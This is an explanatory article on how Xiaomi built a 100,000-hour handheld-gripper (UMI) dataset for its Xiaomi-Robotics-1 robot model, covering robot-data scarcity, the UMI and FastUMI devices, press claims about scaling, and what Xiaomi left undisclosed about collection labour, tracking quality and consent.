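# How Xiaomi built a 100,000-hour handheld-gripper dataset for Xiaomi-Robotics-1

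## Why robot training data is scarce and how a handheld gripper records it

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a robot control model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in July 2026. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot's arms and grippers, and for the base if the robot has wheels. Its most unusual feature is its training data. The technical report, Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), describes more than 100,000 hours of recordings in which people do tasks with handheld grippers and no robot is present. The recording method is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute published in 2024. Xiaomi made these recordings because little of the data that a robot model has to learn from existed.

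### What a robot model learns from

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Developers build a VLA model by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and training it further to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that output movements as text tokens. Many later designs, including Xiaomi's, add a second network that outputs movements as continuous numbers.

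The model is a probability distribution π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ holds the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. Aₜ = (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₂, …) is an action chunk, a short run of future movements that the model predicts together. Chunks help partly because large models are slow. In Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the company's previous model, one prediction takes 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, while the robot takes 30 steps a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. The robot therefore carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. Chunks also limit compounding error. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next prediction tends to be a little worse. With fewer separate predictions, errors have fewer chances to build up.

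Training requires examples that pair an observation with the movements a competent person made next. Both come from a trajectory, a time-ordered record of images, the gripper's position and how far it was open.

A text model can train on any web page without added labels, because the words so far are the input and the next word is the answer. A video of someone folding a towel has the input but not the answer, because the file doesn't record how many millimetres the hand moved, how far it turned or when the fingers closed.

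Robotics researchers sometimes measure the resulting shortage in years. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Berkeley roboticist Goldberg (2025) cites an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time was about one year long. Goldberg also considers online video and simulation as substitutes. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover precise finger and object motion from flat images. Simulators produce images and motor commands together and work well for robots that fly or walk. They do badly at manipulation, which depends on friction, contact and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

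The 100,000-year figure is more useful for illustrating the data shortage than for measuring it. It compares reading time with robot operating time, and Goldberg does not show that a robot needs as much experience as a chatbot needs text. Taken literally, it would mean that Xiaomi's corpus, at a little over 11 years, is still too small by a factor of nearly 9,000. Goldberg was also arguing for a different remedy, which is to put conventionally engineered robots to work and let them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a package-sorting company Goldberg co-founded, does this.

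The sizes of existing datasets show how scarce robot training data is. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists 350 hours for DROID (a widely used collection from 2024), 2,976 hours for AgiBot World Beta, and 3,591 hours for ABC-130K (one of the largest public sets of 2026). Companies have gathered more in private. Kadam and Parsa give about 10,000 hours for π0, the best-known model of the American company Physical Intelligence, and about 20,000 for LingBot-VLA.

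### Teleoperation and its costs

Most of those hours come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a physical robot through the task. Commonly, the operator moves a "leader" arm with the same joints as the robot, and the robot copies every joint angle. Other operators use virtual-reality controllers or a space mouse (a desktop knob that moves and twists in all directions). With these devices, software has to find the joint angles that put the gripper where the operator's hand indicates, a calculation called inverse kinematics. A computer logs the camera images, joint angles and gripper commands. Once the towel is folded, someone shakes it out and puts it back on the table, and the operator starts again. Goldberg likens the work to puppeteering, and each attempt yields only a few minutes of video.

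The recordings are the best kind of robot data because the same robot can execute them directly and they include the real machine's sensor noise, delays and contact behaviour. But every hour requires a robot, an operator, resets, maintenance and safety supervision. *YUBI* (2026), a paper on a rival handheld device, adds operator training to this list. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes output as the number of robots multiplied by the hours they run. Doubling the data therefore requires more robots or more time. AgiBot World used 100 robots to record 2,976 hours, or about 30 hours per robot.

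Teleoperating a robot is also slower than doing the task by hand. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators collected 100 successful demonstrations across six tasks with each method. Teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for picking up and placing an object, and up to 5.33 times as long for clearing a table or folding clothes, which require both hands. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives a similar figure, roughly five times on average. Both papers promote human demonstration and compare robots with human hands, which are quicker than any handheld gripper. These ratios are therefore closer to a ceiling on the time UMI could save than to an estimate of it.

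The speed of data collection may matter less than where it happens. A robot arm with its computer and cameras is awkward to carry into someone's kitchen, so most teleoperation happens in laboratories and purpose-built data factories. The resulting training data covers few different rooms.

### The original UMI gripper

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a handheld version of a robot's gripper that records training data without a robot. The gripper is 3D-printed and has two parallel jaws, soft plastic fingers and a trigger. It weighs 780 grams and opens to 80 millimetres. Its only sensor is a GoPro camera mounted on top, pointing past the fingers.

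The camera has to replace the several fixed cameras used in a laboratory, so Chi and colleagues gave it a fisheye lens with a 155-degree view. When they cropped the images to 69 degrees, about the width of a phone camera's view, success at placing a cup on a saucer fell from 20 out of 20 trials to 11. Two small mirrors at the edges of the view show the scene from other angles, which gives a hint of depth. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials when software flipped the mirrored patches to undo the reversal, in 17 without the flip and in 18 without mirrors. With only 20 trials per condition, the fisheye result is the only one that is clearly more than chance.

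The robot later carries the same fingers and camera in the same relative position, so its view is almost indistinguishable from the one in the recordings. This is the main advantage over ordinary video of people, which shows a human hand where the robot will have a gripper.

After recording, software has to work out the gripper's position and orientation at every moment. It uses simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which follows distinctive points in the image from frame to frame and calculates the camera motion that would make them shift that way. Images from a single camera can't establish scale, because a small scene close by looks the same as a large one further away. The software gets real distances from the accelerometer and gyroscope readings that the GoPro stores in the video file. These readings also let it keep tracking the gripper when the image briefly blurs or shows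 only a blank tabletop.

Chi and colleagues modified the existing program ORB-SLAM3, which needed a long and fragile start-up phase before it could give any position. In their version, the demonstrator first scans the scene slowly for about a minute, and the software builds a map that every later recording in that place starts from. With two grippers, both videos use the same map, so the software can also calculate where one gripper is relative to the other. Measured against a motion-capture system, the average error was 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees in rotation for a single gripper, and 10.1 millimetres for the distance between two.

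Each finger carries a printed square marker in view of the camera, and the distance between the markers in the image shows how wide the gripper is open. The demonstrator calibrates each gripper once by opening and closing it five times on video, which establishes its widest and narrowest positions. Chi and colleagues wanted a continuous width rather than just "open" or "closed" because a robot throwing an object has to let go at the right instant, which depends on the object's size.

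After the scan, the demonstrator starts the camera with a button or a spoken command, does the task, stops the camera and repeats. At the end of the day, the video files go to cloud storage, and a script turns them into trajectories.

### Running the result on a robot arm

A trajectory from a handheld gripper contains no joint angles, and its coordinates refer to a map of somebody's kitchen. Neither means anything to a robot. UMI gets round this by expressing every movement relative to the gripper's current pose. Write Tₜ for the position and orientation of the gripper at time t, as a transformation matrix. The action k steps ahead is then

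aₜ₊ₖ = Tₜ⁻¹ Tₜ₊ₖ

which amounts to an instruction such as "4 centimetres forward and 10 degrees clockwise from here". The map drops out. If a different map shifted and rotated all poses by some G, the action would be (G Tₜ)⁻¹(G Tₜ₊ₖ), which is again Tₜ⁻¹ Tₜ₊ₖ. On the robot, the controller multiplies its own current gripper pose by the predicted action to get a target, and inverse kinematics turns the target into joint angles.

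Chi and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on the cup task. When each movement was specified relative to the previous step, which lets errors add up, the robot succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. With absolute positions in the robot's frame, it succeeded in only 5, which the researchers attribute to imprecise calibration between the map and the robot. Better calibration might make absolute positions work in a laboratory, but it seems impractical across thousands of homes.

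The other mismatch is timing. In a recording, image and movement are simultaneous. On a robot, the image arrives late, the model takes time to compute, and the arm and gripper each respond with their own delay. The researchers measured every delay, aligned the inputs to the slowest one, discarded predicted movements whose time had already passed, and sent the remaining commands early. This raised successes from 69 to 105 out of 120 in a task where the robot tossed objects into bins, though it matters less for slow tasks.

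The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement sequence. After training on 305 recordings, it placed the cup in all 20 trials on a UR5 robot arm. The same trained network succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a different arm, a Franka.

A test outside the laboratory best explains later interest in the method. Three people spent 12 person-hours recording 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor spots, or about one every 31 seconds of labour. The trained policy then succeeded in 43 of 60 trials in two places that were not in its training data, a café table and a wet stone fountain. A policy with the same pre-trained vision network but only laboratory recordings did not move towards the cup. The test covered one task with one kind of object, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose robots. It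 does show that recording in many places can determine whether a policy works in new ones, and that variety is the hardest thing to get from teleoperation.

### Cost, speed and weak points

The parts for the 2024 gripper cost $73, and the camera with its accessories $298. To compare speeds, Chi and colleagues had the same operator work for 15 minutes with each method, including resets. On the cup task, UMI was more than three times as fast as teleoperation and reached 48% of bare-hand speed. On the tossing task, it reached 64% of bare-hand speed, while teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations. However, the teleoperation setup used a space mouse, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that leader arms proved more reliable and efficient than space mice. UMI's advantage over a good leader-follower rig is therefore probably smaller.

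The method has three weaknesses that matter for a large corpus.

- **Lost tracking.** SLAM needs visible texture, and Chi and colleagues name plain white rooms as a failure case. Open a cupboard, and the door may fill the camera's view for several seconds. If the software loses its place, the recorded movements are wrong even though the video looks fine. Ye and colleagues add that it is difficult to check such a trajectory without running it on a robot.
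- **No force signal.** The person feels how hard the gripper presses on a drawer or a plug, but the device does not record it. The soft fingers help a little, since they deform under pressure and the recorded width therefore reflects how tightly they squeeze. A later Stanford project with Amazon, the Biomimetics and Dextrous Manipulation Lab's *UMI-FT*, puts a force and torque sensor in each fingertip.
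- **Movements a robot cannot make.** A human arm reaches poses and speeds that a given robot does not. UMI filters out such recordings, but the filter needs to know which arm will run the policy and where its base will stand, and usually nobody knows that at recording time. Both of the Franka's failures on the cup task were of this kind, with a joint hitting its limit.

Even when all three go well, the recordings contain nothing about the robot's own joints, motors and delays. This is why Ye and colleagues regard UMI data as a complement to robot data, not a replacement for it.

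### What FastUMI changed

Zhaxizhuoma, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Chinese universities, wanted to make the device easier to use at scale (*FastUMI*, 2024). They had found that UMI's tracking worked poorly in tasks with long occlusions, such as opening hinged lids and doors, and that it needed fiddly calibration. The original device was also designed for robots with one particular industrial gripper.

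Their main change was to track the gripper with an Intel RealSense T265 instead of computing its path from the GoPro video. The T265 is an off-the-shelf tracking camera with its own motion sensor, and it outputs position and orientation 200 times a second. The GoPro still films, at 60 frames a second, and the software pairs every third frame with the pose closest in time, giving 20 synchronised steps a second. The software still measures the gripper's opening from printed markers. If d is the distance between the markers in pixels, the width is (d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min) times the full opening.

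The device is also not tied to any one robot. Fingertips with a standard outer shape and different inner shapes slide onto common grippers, and an adjustable mount positions the robot's camera so that the bottom edge of the image lines up with the bottom of the fingertips.

The new tracker is more convenient, but not clearly more accurate. Its average error was 10.5 millimetres for picking up a cup, 17.7 for opening a container and about 23 for placing a drink can inside a cabinet, where the walls block most of the view. UMI's 6.1 millimetres came from other recordings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give little support to the statement in the conference version, *FastUMI* (2025), that the swap does not compromise accuracy. Despite these errors, robots trained with two standard learning methods put the can away in 12 and 13 of 15 trials, perhaps because a wrist camera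 lets a robot correct its course as it approaches.

The T265 also drifts after sudden movements. Operators correct this by returning the device to a printed groove on the table, where the tracker recognises its starting point, or by restarting it. For *FastUMI-100K*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 trajectories with a two-gripper version. They started both devices from slots a known distance apart instead of using a shared map as UMI did, and their software deleted any recording in which the path jumped implausibly fast. FastUMI still lacked force sensing, and its cable to a computer made it less portable than UMI.

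### Where Xiaomi started

Before it used handheld grippers, Xiaomi collected robot data by teleoperation. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, from February 2026, trained on the company's own teleoperated recordings, 338 hours of taking Lego constructions apart and 400 hours of folding towels, as well as on open robot datasets including DROID and MolmoAct. The robot portion of its training data totaled about 200 million timesteps, or roughly 1,850 hours if all of it ran at 30 steps a second, though the open datasets may use other rates.

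The tests on real robots covered the same two tasks. This was reasonable because Xiaomi Robotics mainly wanted fast, smooth control, not breadth. At about 370 hours per task, however, covering 270 household tasks would take 100,000 hours of operating time on physical robots. Tasks share skills, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. Five months later, the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 report described teleoperation as slow, costly and tied to hardware, and the resulting recordings as highly redundant.

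## How Xiaomi and the press argued that data was the bottleneck

When Xiaomi released the model on 16 July 2026, Xiaomi Robotics wrote on the launch page that scarce data had limited robot models "more than anything else" and left robots behind chatbots. The company calls its gripper recordings "embodiment-free" data because they are made without a robot body, and concludes that pre-training on them "breaks the robot data bottleneck". Much of the press repeated this with fewer qualifications than Xiaomi's own technical report.

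### Xiaomi's argument

Pieced together from the launch page and the report, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language and vision models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power.
2. Robot models would improve in the same way if they had comparable data.
3. Teleoperation cannot supply that data, because it is slow, costly, tied to particular hardware and repetitive.
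4. Scarce data has therefore held robot models back more than anything else has.
5. People with handheld grippers can record enough varied data, and what a model learns from it carries over to robots.
6. Pre-training on such recordings therefore removes the bottleneck.

The statements about language models and teleoperation are observations. The Xiaomi Robotics report cites research in which language models improved predictably as data, computing power and model size grew together. The costs of teleoperation are also well documented.

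The idea that robots would follow the same pattern was a prediction. The report cites only "early evidence" for it, and the launch page describes the effect of very large-scale training on robots as largely an open question. This is a fair description of the field, but it weakens the claim that data was the main obstacle. If nobody had trained a robot model at that scale, there was no way to know that scarce data mattered most. Poor labels, missing touch signals and clumsy grippers could also hold robots back, and more recordings of the same kind would not fix those problems.

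In one experiment, missing labels held a robot model back, rather than too little data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Physical Intelligence released in April. The researchers sorted their laundry-folding recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. When the training data included notes on how fast and how well each attempt went, the model kept improving as the dataset grew. Without the notes, adding the weaker recordings could make it worse.

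Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours with handheld grippers in over 1,700 settings, so the method can produce large amounts of data. Xiaomi tested separately whether that data improves a robot with a different body, and success on real robots rose with the amount of pre-training data.

Xiaomi also uses "bottleneck" in two senses. In the report's introduction, it means the historical data shortage that motivated the project. Xiaomi later uses the word for a narrower conclusion from its tests, about what one particular model needs next. Larger models reduced prediction error less than larger datasets did, so the company suggests that models of this size "may already be sufficient" for the current data, which would make data volume "the primary bottleneck for further generalization". This could be true even if something other than data had held the field back until then.

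Xiaomi's tests of how dataset size affects performance used at most about 20,000 hours, a fifth of the corpus, which the report attributes to a limited compute budget. In this experiment, then, the bottleneck was computing power. That doesn't refute the wider argument, since comparing dataset sizes requires several training runs and the final model did train on the whole corpus. But it is an awkward detail for an announcement about scarce data, and both the launch page and the summary posted with the paper on the model-sharing site Hugging Face leave it out. In that summary, Xiaomi Robotics reported "no clear sign of performance saturation". The report also mentions no saturation, but adds that the gains shrink as the dataset grows.

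Xiaomi has acted as though robot data were still scarce, even with the gripper recordings. The day before the launch, it introduced Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a model for generating robot data. In December it introduced a successor that generates and edits scenes as a robot's head and wrist cameras would see them, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026). Synthetic scenes may simply complement the recordings, but Xiaomi's work on them suggests that it wants kinds of data that people with grippers do not provide.

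### How the coverage differed

The boldest articles appeared in China within hours of the launch. Xin (2026), writing for the technology site IT168, claimed in the headline *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law* that Xiaomi was the first in China to verify a scaling law for robots. Sanbei (2026) made a similar claim in *小米扔深水炸弹* ("Xiaomi drops a depth charge"), an article for the technology outlet Zhidx that the news portal ifeng also carried. In the text, Sanbei attributes the claim to Xiaomi and limits it to China, but the full headline omits both qualifications and puts "100,000h of real data" directly before "first systematic verification".

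In language-model research, a scaling law is an equation fitted to small training runs that predicts the error of larger ones. Xin explains it more loosely, as a promise that a model will keep improving steadily with more data and parameters without easily hitting a ceiling. Xiaomi's English texts use a more modest term, "scaling behavior", for the company's own result.

Both articles state that the tests ran from 2,500 to 20,000 hours. Neither mentions that 20,000 hours is only a fifth of the corpus, and Xin writes that the full 100,000 hours confirmed the law. A short report by ifeng's own technology desk gives the same range and makes no claim about being first.

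Xin and Sanbei probably took some of their wording from shared Xiaomi press material, though one writer could have copied the other. They describe the model's lead on one benchmark in nearly identical sentences, using the same unusual adjective for a lead that no rival comes close to. Both also end by fitting three days of Xiaomi announcements into a "body, data, model" loop.

The company's wording is easier to trace in the shorter items. National Business Daily attributed its brief to Xiaomi's official account, including the statement that the model "truly" works out of the box, meaning in an unfamiliar place without further training. On 5 August, when Xiaomi released the code, ifeng Tech's *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026) used almost the same sentence, but left out "truly" and replaced the attribution with "it is understood that".

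In two paragraphs, TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives the size of the two training datasets, describes what the release includes, and puts "out-of-the-box" in quotation marks. It doesn't mention scaling or a bottleneck, so leaving out the 20,000 hours isn't misleading.

The omission matters more in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. The article describes the corpus as 100,000 hours and then shows a chart running from 12.5 to 100 percent of the data. A reader would naturally take 100 percent to mean 100,000 hours, but it means 20,000.

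The headline also overstates the results. It fits the prediction errors, but in the robot trials, quadrupling the model's size raised success by 18 percentage points and increasing the dataset eightfold raised it by 22, so model size helped at least as much per doubling. The article also says that data brought bigger gains than "compute", but Xiaomi varied the number of parameters. Compute is the total amount of calculation in training, which depends on both the model's size and how many examples it processes.

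The Russian site SecurityLab made a different mistake in its headline, *Xiaomi скормила роботу 100 000 часов видео* ("Xiaomi fed a robot 100,000 hours of video"; Antipov, 2026). The article itself correctly describes recordings of gripper movements, and otherwise follows Xiaomi's launch page closely. It repeats Xiaomi's claim that the curve had not levelled off, without saying how many hours the tests covered.

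Calling the recordings video leaves out the measured movements, which were the reason for making them. The distinction would matter less if robots could learn well from plain video, and The Decoder mentions a project that suggests they might. Orca, a model from the Chinese research institute BAAI, learned from 125,000 hours of video without action labels and matched π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on five manipulation tasks. Five tasks are a small sample, but if the result holds more widely, the shortage that Xiaomi set out to fix is less fundamental than Xiaomi assumed.

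### Two reservations

Of these outlets, only The Decoder raised doubts about what the results mean. It expressed one of its doubts in a picture caption, writing that Xiaomi's model beat the runner-up on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo by about 58%, but that absolute success rates "remain low". The model succeeded in only 13.93% of attempts, so even if Xiaomi has removed a bottleneck, it has not yet produced a dependable robot.

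The other doubt is whether the model generalises. Sanbei took the rising success rates in unfamiliar homes as a sign that it had learned general abilities rather than fixed movement templates. The Decoder suggested that this is hard to know. It noted that Physical Intelligence drew criticism in April for claiming that π0.7 could generalise when it may have been recalling similar training data. It added that Xiaomi's emphasis on data makes the question harder to resolve. A larger dataset is more likely to contain something close to any given test.

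### The dispute over π0.7

In its April post announcing the model, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence reported the first signs of "compositional generalization", the ability to combine skills from different tasks to do a new one. Its main example was a robot putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations.

Given only the instruction to load the sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with one short command at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on the coaching commands so that it could issue them instead. With this model, the robot did the task without a coach or any new teleoperated recordings.

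Physical Intelligence also did a long search of its training data to find out where the robot had learned about air fryers. It found two of its own episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some recordings in DROID, the public dataset. The company published these clips and described them as "quite different" from what its robot did.

The Decoder looked at the clips and disagreed. *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that a robot arm in DROID opens an air fryer drawer and places a bottle inside, which is structurally very close to the supposedly new task. The article compares this to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text and a model may score well by remembering the answers.

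Ai and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They write that the data contain so many scenes and behaviours that it is difficult in practice to establish which tasks are truly "unseen", and that the model may succeed mainly by "remixing" what it has seen elsewhere. But they regard remixing as the essence of compositional generalisation. It makes little difference to someone who wants a robot to do a new job whether the behaviour is wholly new or a new combination of old parts.

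The air fryer experiment is weak evidence for either side. The robot wasn't simply replaying the DROID clip, which shows a different robot handling a different object. But it could not finish the task until a person gave it the order of the steps, and each step was fairly ordinary. The experiment is better evidence that π0.7 can follow short commands in a new setting than that it can work out a new task.

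Other experiments in the same paper separate recall from generalisation better. In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to do the reverse, which a model that only repeated its training would get wrong, and it did far better than the company's two previous models. They also had it fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms on which they had never recorded any folding. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as ten experienced teleoperators trying the task on those arms for the first time (80.6%). The training data did include folding on smaller robots, whose operators had often tilted the gripper, whereas π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above. The result is therefore evidence that the model can transfer a familiar task to a new robot, but not that it can learn a new task.

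More data makes it harder to tell whether a model is generalising or has already seen something close to the test. In another experiment, removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that variety helps the model generalise. But a more varied dataset also contains more near-copies of the test tasks, which would explain the result equally well.

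Whether robots can recombine skills or mostly need a close match in their training data may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to Xiaomi's argument. If they can recombine skills, a large but finite corpus could prepare them for many tasks that nobody recorded. If they mostly need a close match, somebody has to record nearly every task, and each new task again requires more data.

This objection applies less to Xiaomi's out-of-the-box trials than to the air fryer, because Xiaomi claims less for them. All four tasks, among them putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, appear in the post-training data, and only the rooms and the particular objects were new. The objection applies more to a separate set of tests, in which the model learned supposedly new tasks, such as loading a washing machine, from a few hours of demonstrations. Xiaomi Robotics states that these tasks were absent from its in-house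 robot data, but they may still occur in the gripper recordings. Among 2.4 million episodes, it would be surprising if nobody had loaded a washing machine. Xiaomi could check this more easily than Physical Intelligence could, since the whole corpus has text descriptions that a program could search.

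## What is known about how the 100,000 hours were collected

Xiaomi has described what the corpus contains in a few sentences and one figure, but has published almost nothing about how people recorded it. Dividing the published totals by one another still gives some idea of what the recordings are like and how much labour they took.

### The published figures

According to Xiaomi Robotics' technical report, the data comes from UMI grippers and "egocentric cameras", which film from the wearer's viewpoint. The original UMI device's only camera is on the gripper, so it captures little of the room when the hand is inside a cupboard or a bag. A worn camera can keep both hands and their surroundings in view, as a camera on a robot's head would. Xiaomi does not say where on the body people wore the camera, or whether every recording includes its footage.

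The report lists the settings as households, commercial premises, industrial sites, offices and outdoor spaces. Its overview figure, which The Decoder describes, also shows restaurants and gives totals of 100,000 hours, 2.4 million episodes, 1,700 scenarios and more than 260 tasks. Word clouds show common objects and verbs, but the report doesn't list the tasks or break down the hours by setting.

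Knowing what share of the corpus was recorded in homes would help in judging the robot trials, because all four out-of-the-box tasks are household chores. The results would be better evidence of transfer from one kind of setting to another if homes make up a tenth of the corpus than if they make up most of it, in which case the model spent most of its pre-training on places like the test sites.

The report also includes the instructions for five UMI clips. In one, a person puts a brown bottle on a refrigerator shelf with the left hand and a bag of food with the right. The other four show someone moving a pillow along a sofa, putting snacks into a box on a shelf, moving a box beside a sink, and wiping a sports shoe with one hand while holding it in the other. The clips come from a set of about 1,000 hours that people labelled for post-training. Xiaomi does not say whether that set overlaps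 with the 100,000 hours, but the clips probably give a fair idea of what the larger dataset contains.

Dividing the totals gives these averages:

| Unit | Recording time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | 2.5 minutes | 1 |
| One scenario | 59 hours | about 1,400 |
| One task | 385 hours | about 9,200 |

Xiaomi's totals are approximate, since it rounds them and gives most of them as minimums. They also don't show how the hours are divided among tasks, so a few common tasks could account for half the hours.

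The average Xiaomi episode lasts two and a half minutes, which is long for a single movement, so it probably contains a whole chore or the same action with several objects. By comparison, each cup demonstration in the 2024 UMI test took about 31 seconds of labour.

The grippers let Xiaomi cover 260 tasks, up from the two it had recorded by teleoperation for its previous model, and in far more places. The 385 hours per task are close to the roughly 370 hours for each of the earlier two, so the data per task grew little if "task" means roughly the same thing in both cases.

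### What counts as a scenario

Xiaomi does not define "scenario", so it is hard to tell how many more places its dataset covers. The Decoder takes the word to mean an environment. If so, collectors spent an average of 59 hours in each place, compared with 24 minutes for the 2024 collectors, who spent 12 person-hours on 30 places. Xiaomi's dataset is more than 8,000 times as long as the 2024 one but would cover only about 57 times as many places.

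The comparison is a little unfair to Xiaomi, since the 2024 team recorded one task and Xiaomi recorded many. If collectors did 20 tasks in each scenario, they would have spent about three hours on each task there. Even so, if variety of places matters as much for larger models as it did in the 2024 test, the number of scenarios (1,700) may be a better guide to the dataset's value than the number of hours (100,000).

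There are at least two other ways to count scenarios. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots How to Do Work* (Hu, 2026), an article for the business news service Yicai, includes an interview with a collector whose clients often want the same task done in several environments, such as folding clothes on a bed, beside a sofa and next to a washing machine. If Xiaomi counted that way, one flat could contain several scenarios, and the corpus might cover only a few hundred buildings. But if a scenario is a category, such as "hotel room", the corpus could cover many thousands of places.

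### How much labour this implies

If one person recorded 1,000 usable hours a year, the 100,000 hours would take 100 person-years to collect. That rate assumes that about half of a full-time working year goes to travel, setting up, putting objects back and failed attempts. At 500 usable hours a year, the total would be 200 person-years, and at 1,500 it would be about 67.

Another rough estimate of the labor uses the number of episodes. Wang Yanan, the collector in Hu's article, can record more than 200 clips a day in a home. At 200 a day, 2.4 million episodes would take 12,000 working days, or 48 person-years of 250 days each. That is likely too low, because Wang's clips are probably shorter than Xiaomi's average episode. Recording 200 episodes of that average length would take more than eight hours without breaks.

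Both calculations assume that each hour in the dataset took one hour of a person's work. Someone working with a gripper in each hand produces two hours of gripper movement per hour. Xiaomi probably counts this as one hour, but if it counts each gripper separately, the labour could be as little as half of what was calculated.

Most of the 100,000 hours must have been recorded by a much larger group than the people credited in the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 report, which does not mention such a group. The report lists 33 contributors and thanks another 21 people. If those 54 people had done all the recording, each would have spent about 1,850 hours on it, which is most of a working year, and had no time left to build the model.

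At the 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month that Wang usually earns, wages for 100 person-years would cost 7.2 to 8.4 million yuan, or a little over $1 million at the exchange rate in Hu's article. Xiaomi may have paid quite different rates, and this estimate leaves out devices, supervision, a contractor's margin, data storage, access to shops and factories, and recordings that turned out to be useless. But even if the full cost was ten times the wages, a company of Xiaomi's size could afford it, which supports its argument that handheld grippers make large datasets practical.

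Xin writes that recording without robots fundamentally solves the problem of expensive data collection, but neither the article nor Xiaomi says how much the corpus cost.

### What Xiaomi has not disclosed

The technical report leaves out most of what someone would need to know to repeat the collection or judge its quality:

- who made the recordings, and whether they were employees, contractors or volunteers
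- how many devices they used, and of what design
- when recording began and ended
- in which countries it took place
- what the collectors earned and what the whole effort cost
- how software tracked the grippers, and how accurately
- whether anyone checked the recordings and removed bad ones
- whether the people who live or work in the filmed places gave consent.

A second version of the report, from 22 July, does not fill these gaps. Xiaomi Robotics repeats the main totals in its Hugging Face post without explaining how it obtained the recordings. As of early December 2026, neither Xiaomi nor any supplier appears to have said publicly who made the recordings.

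Sanbei adds that Xiaomi developed the portable recording device itself. This is plausible for an electronics company, and Sanbei may have heard it from Xiaomi. But the article is imprecise in places. It describes the 100,000 hours as "not entirely" from robots, but Xiaomi says none of them are. It also gives about 11,000 hours for the post-training data, while the report gives about 10,000. Developing the device could also mean anything from designing a new one to putting different cameras on a published gripper. The report mentions only "UMI devices" and cites the 2024 paper.

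Even if Xiaomi designed the device, it could have had someone else use it to collect the data. In the report, Xiaomi writes "we collect" about its robot data but "we curate" about the corpus. On the launch page, Xiaomi Robotics likewise writes that it "collected" the robot recordings, which it calls "in-house data", and that it "uses" the UMI trajectories. The difference in wording may be accidental, and it is compatible with Xiaomi employing the collectors, hiring a contractor, buying finished recordings, or some mixture of these.

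Xiaomi labelled the corpus with Qwen3.5, a vision-language model that Alibaba introduced in February 2026, so the labelling took place between then and the July launch. Recording could have started much earlier. If each person recorded 1,000 usable hours per year, collecting 100,000 hours would have taken about 200 people over six months, or about 50 over two years.

The missing details about tracking and filtering matter most for the model. Earlier devices had average position errors of about 6 to 23 millimetres. Xiaomi measures pre-training progress by comparing predicted movements with recorded ones. If the tracking was poor, some of those recorded movements are wrong, including those Xiaomi held back for testing.

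It is also unclear what happened to recordings in which the software lost track of the gripper altogether. Xiaomi Robotics mentions removing idle stretches, but only from the post-training data. The corpus was probably filtered to some extent, since even simple software can delete a path that jumps across the room. But if tracking had failed in just 5% of it, that would be 5,000 hours of wrong movements, more than all of AgiBot World Beta. Unmarked weak recordings could have made the model worse, as in Physical Intelligence's laundry experiment. Xiaomi's results suggest that the corpus was good enough to be useful, but they don't show how much better a cleaner one would have been.

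The report does not mention consent from residents, co-workers or customers, or any step to blur faces or remove private details, though Xiaomi may have done all of this without writing about it. Xiaomi's recordings include many homes. A gripper camera mostly films objects at close range, but a worn camera can also film faces, family photographs, letters and computer screens. The same questions apply to the 7,200 hours of robot data, which also come from real homes.

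### How other companies staff this work

Accounts of other companies show how such collection can be organised, though none of them mentions a connection to Xiaomi's corpus.

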